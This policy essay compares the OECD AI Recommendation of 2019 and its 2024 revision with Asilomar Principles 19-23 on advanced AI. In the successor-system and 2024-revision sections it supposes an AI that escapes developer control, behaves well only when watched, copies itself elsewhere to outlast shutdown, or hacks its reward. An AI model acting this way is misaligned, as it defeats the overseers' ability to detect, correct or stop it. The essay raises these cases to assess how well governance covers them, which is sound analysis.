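The preamble to the OECD text says, in a sentence about why trust matters for the spread of AI, that "the nature of future AI applications and their implications may be hard to foresee". This concerns what people will do with the technology, whereas Principle 19 concerns how capable the technology might become. Someone who was certain that AI would never match a human being could still accept the OECD's wording.

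More of Principle 20 survived. The OECD recognised that AI is transforming societies, and in clause 2.4 it asked governments to "prepare for the transformation of the world of work and of society". This is a duty to plan, and arguably more than the EU guidelines kept of the same principle. But the rest of the clause is about skills and jobs. A government with a good retraining scheme would have done most of what the clause recommends, which would be a modest response to the possible turning point in the history of life that Principle 20 describes.

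Under clause 2.5, governments should encourage international initiatives "to garner long-term expertise on AI". "Long-term" describes the expertise, so many years of studying existing systems such as spam filters would qualify. Work on distant risks could also qualify, but the clause doesn't require it. The drafters may have been thinking of the International Panel on AI that Canada and France were then setting up, since the OECD's background note mentions it. The OECD described that panel's mission as guiding the responsible adoption of AI.

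Clause 1.4(c), which calls for continuous risk management, is the closest match to Principle 21. Principle 21 also requires efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", but the 2019 clause has no such requirement. The OECD's book of the same year uses "commensurate" in a passage on choosing how to reduce risks, but the word is a stock term in risk management, so its use there is poor evidence that the OECD borrowed it from Principle 21.

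Principle 23 has no real match. The OECD's aim of sharing AI's benefits "broadly and fairly" doesn't restrict who may build a superintelligence or whom it should serve.

### Does general risk management cover catastrophe?

A defender of the 2019 text could reply that it did not need to name catastrophe. Clause 1.4(c) covers "risks related to AI systems", which would include catastrophic ones, and the word "including" before its four examples (privacy, digital security, safety and bias) leaves the list open. The duty also starts at the design stage, before a company has anything to release. General wording also suits the OECD's aim of a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", since a list of disasters feared in 2019 would probably have missed some that people worry about now.

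The reply shows that clause 1.4(c) allows a company to plan for catastrophe, and a critic can cite the clause against a company that doesn't. The difficulty lies in the method of risk management. The OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019), a chapter of the book, divides risk management into six steps, of which the third is to assess the risks and the last is to monitor the results. These steps could work well for a company with delivery robots. If its robots bump into a pedestrian once in every 10,000 trips, the company can slow them down near crossings, count again, and repeat until collisions are rare.

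Monitoring only helps if people can recover from the failures they observe. When a single failure would be irreversible, the company has to rely on its forecast in the third step, and it has the least evidence for this kind of forecast.

The chapter does consider more than harm to individual users. In its example, many lenders, insurers and employers use the same small set of AI tools, so one error causes the same person a series of setbacks. It concludes that policy discussions should consider the total harm. But the total in this example is a sum of small harms, each of which somebody could notice and correct. The chapter doesn't discuss a single event that harms everyone at once.

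The OECD also divides the duty among AI actors according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act". This is sensible for a self-driving car, because the sensor maker, the software company and the fleet operator can each check their own part. It works less well if ten banks each release a trading agent that is safe on its own but the ten agents together crash a market, because every bank may have managed its own risks properly. Principle 21 doesn't specify who should act either, but it applies to the risk itself, so someone could at least ask why nobody was planning for the crash.

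A general duty therefore allows companies to consider catastrophic risks but does not prompt them to. A company that works through the clause will look for bias because the OECD named it, but whether it looks for anything worse depends on what its managers already believe.

### A system that trains its successor

The difference matters most for recursive self-improvement. A company could build an AI system, A, whose only job is to design and train a more capable successor, B. A chooses the data, writes the training code and tests the results, all inside the company's data centre, and has no customers. When B is ready, it takes over and starts on its own successor, C.

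Asilomar Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve themselves in a way that could make them much better quickly. A fits that description from its first day, so the company needs its controls in place before anyone knows whether B will be dangerous. Principle 22 doesn't specify the controls, but an obvious one would be having a human decide whether each successor starts work. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 similarly matched levels of containment to types of experiment, without waiting for proof that a particular experiment would do harm.

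The test in OECD clause 1.4 is only whether a system poses an "unreasonable safety risk". The better reading seems to be that the company should already be managing B's risks while A is training it, because B is an AI system too and its lifecycle begins with its design. The company might instead look only at A and decide that it passes, because in normal use A writes code and runs tests, and nobody gets hurt. The company couldn't pass the responsibility for B's risks to A, because the OECD's duties apply to people and organisations.

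Even on this reading, the company has to decide for itself what is unreasonable. The consumer laws the OECD points to offer little guidance, because neither A nor B is on sale. Suppose the engineers estimate that B has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping their control, and consider this acceptable. Nothing in the clause rules this out. They can then make the same judgement about C, although they will know less about it because B designed it. At one in 1,000 for each generation, the chance of losing control at some point in fifty generations is about 5%. A company that assesses one system at a time might never calculate this cumulative risk.

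Under the EU guidelines, the company should match its safety measures to each system's capabilities. It should also develop and test those measures in advance if it can foresee particularly high risks from the development process.

The OECD's approach does avoid the mistake of requiring strict controls on programs that pose little risk. *The technical landscape*, another chapter of the OECD's 2019 book, describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Within 40 days it had surpassed every earlier version, and it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. A literal reading of Principle 22 would have required DeepMind to place strict controls on the program even though it could only play Go, while a test based on actual risk would not have.

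A sensible rule could combine the two approaches by placing self-improving systems under strict control unless the developer shows that a particular system is harmless. DeepMind could have shown this easily. The company with systems A and B would find it much harder, and clause 1.4 doesn't require it to do so.

### Why the 2019 text left out advanced AI

OECD staff knew about AGI. *The technical landscape* has a box on it that draws on a 2017 OECD publication. According to the box, views on AGI "vary widely", but experts agree that its arrival, "perhaps sometime during the 21st century", would greatly amplify AI's opportunities and risks. The OECD had therefore published this assessment about a year before AIGO first met.

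AIGO also had members who could have raised the subject, since Jack Clark and Verity Harding came from companies that openly aimed to build AGI. However, 33 of the 55 members on the OECD list represented governments or the European Commission, and many of these came from ministries of economics, industry or digital affairs. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had a seat.

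The group had a different task. Its parent committee deals with what the OECD calls "issues related to digitalisation and innovation". A warning that AI might one day threaten humanity doesn't obviously serve the committee's aim of promoting trust in AI and its adoption.

Earlier OECD work had the same emphasis. Glance (2017), in *What should governments be doing about the rise of artificial intelligence?*, reported on the OECD's AI conference of October 2017. Participants mainly discussed machine learning, and many thought data was the area most in need of regulation. Glance noted that the most influential applications were "examples of pattern recognition and not general intelligence". According to its foreword, the OECD book aims for a shared understanding of AI "in the present and near term". The committee cleared the book for publication on 10 April 2019, less than four weeks after approving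 the draft Recommendation.

The best evidence is *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides by two OECD staff members dated 10 October 2018, when AIGO had held only one of its four meetings. The slides give inclusive growth, well-being, human values, transparency, explainability and accountability as examples of principles that AIGO might scope. For governments, they suggest dialogue, innovation, access to data and international co-operation. Most of these reappear in the headings or clauses of the final text. Advanced AI is not among the examples or among the policy issues elsewhere in the slides.

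*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account of that first meeting by TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, gives the same impression. TUAC expected the principles to cover democratic values, the operation of AI systems and government policy. Its own priorities included bargaining rights, retraining and the quality of data.

None of these accounts records a debate about advanced AI, and neither does the OECD's background note to the Recommendation or its abstract for the paper on AIGO's deliberations. The EU group's quarrel became public because members described it to journalists, and an argument inside AIGO might have stayed private. Governments may also have objected when the committee turned AIGO's output into a draft. But the outline was so settled by October 2018 that the most likely explanation is that nobody had to remove the longer-term principles, because they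 were outside the task from the start.

*The technical landscape* reports that a subgroup of AIGO meant its description of an AI system to apply to "short- and long-term time horizons". So the experts did consider the long term, but they tried to prepare for it with broad definitions instead of clauses about particular dangers. The definition lasted only until 2023, when the OECD removed its reference to human-defined objectives.

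### The OECD's later work on advanced AI

On 20 October 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the OECD held a closed workshop on future risks from AI. The workshop was part of a project on "Emerging Global Existential Risks", a phrase very unlike the language of the Recommendation. According to the OECD summary, participants agreed that AI could produce critical risks, "including potential existential risks", which deserve governments' attention. They thought many of these risks grow with a system's capability, so governments should address them early.

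The experts also identified milestones on the way to AGI. An important one would be when large models trained partly by reinforcement learning began to act directly in the world, for example by using the internet to carry out tasks for people. AI agents now do this routinely. The experts saw existing failures, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified reward, as small versions of the larger dangers. They also said that there was very little understanding of how significant AI risks are.

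This is much closer to Principle 21 than anything in the 2019 text, and its connection to Asilomar is easier to see. The eleven outside experts included Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Jack Clark, the Asilomar attendee from AIGO, who was by then at Anthropic. But most of the eleven worked for AI companies or for organisations concerned with the risks of advanced technology, and no government official took part. Their agreement shows that the OECD was willing to listen, but it is little evidence of what its member countries thought.

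The OECD then set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. In a 2023 description of the group, the OECD acknowledged that views differ on how likely AGI is and when it might arrive, but reported a broad consensus among experts that AGI "should be planned for, and its risks mitigated well ahead of its development". This statement restores most of Principle 19, which also starts from a lack of consensus, and some of Principles 20 and 21, because it calls for planning and mitigation in advance.

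Two of the group's three co-chairs, Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, had taken part in the Asilomar conference. The third, Michael Schönstein, had represented Germany in AIGO. Asilomar participants therefore had a far more prominent role in the OECD's work on AGI than in drafting its principles.

The group's influence is limited by design. It advises informally, meets for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and can't amend the Recommendation. OECD (2024) called the group a "core component" of the organisation's work on AI futures when it held its fifth meeting in June 2024. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, an account from one participant's company, describes a "notable divide" among policymakers and researchers at a meeting later that year over how likely and urgent the risks of AGI are. A participant's summary for business readers is a weak source, but the divide is unsurprising,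 and governments are unlikely to agree on a clause about AGI if they disagree about whether it is coming.

### The 2024 revision

Ministers revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. To prepare, the OECD had sent governments a questionnaire that included questions about the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI models, taken from a G7 survey on generative AI. The resulting report found the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but proposed several updates, including one on harmful or undesired behaviour.

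Under the new clause 1.4(b), mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", to ensure that AI systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The 2019 text mentioned the decision to retire a system in its lifecycle definition, but no clause required anyone to be able to carry it out.

This is the only part of the revision that brings the Recommendation noticeably closer to Principle 22. In the successor example, the company would need to have a way to stop B in place before anything went wrong, even though people would use it only afterward. The clause also applies to ordinary systems that Principle 22 does not cover, such as a hospital's triage software that starts sending urgent cases home.

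The clause still falls well short of strict control. "As appropriate" lets a developer argue that its system doesn't need such a mechanism, and the clause doesn't specify who should provide one. Someone also has to notice the undesired behaviour, which could be hard if B behaved well whenever its engineers were watching. The company could let B start training C without asking anyone, provided that it could switch B off. The OECD text still doesn't mention self-replication, and if B had copied itself to computers elsewhere, switching off the original would achieve little.

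The 2024 revision did less for Principle 21. It moved the duty to manage risks to clause 1.5, on accountability, where the duty now includes co-operation between AI actors, their suppliers and users. That could help with dangers that no single company can see, such as the market crash caused by ten trading agents. The new list of risks covers harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property. It omits catastrophic risks, although the OECD's own experts had discussed existential risks eighteen months earlier.

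The revision added nothing on Principles 19 and 20, since the preamble still has the same sentences on transformation and on applications that are hard to foresee. For Principle 23, the nearest later development is again outside the Recommendation. The experts at the 2022 workshop urged governments to limit "excessive power concentration in AI", because a few very powerful companies could make decisions without being held accountable. Their proposal overlaps with Asilomar's objection to a superintelligence that serves one organisation, but it doesn't require developers of superintelligence to build it for the benefit of humanity.

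The OECD's 2026 edition lists only two revisions, in November 2023 and May 2024. The committee responsible for the Recommendation must report on it again within five years of the last revision, by May 2029.
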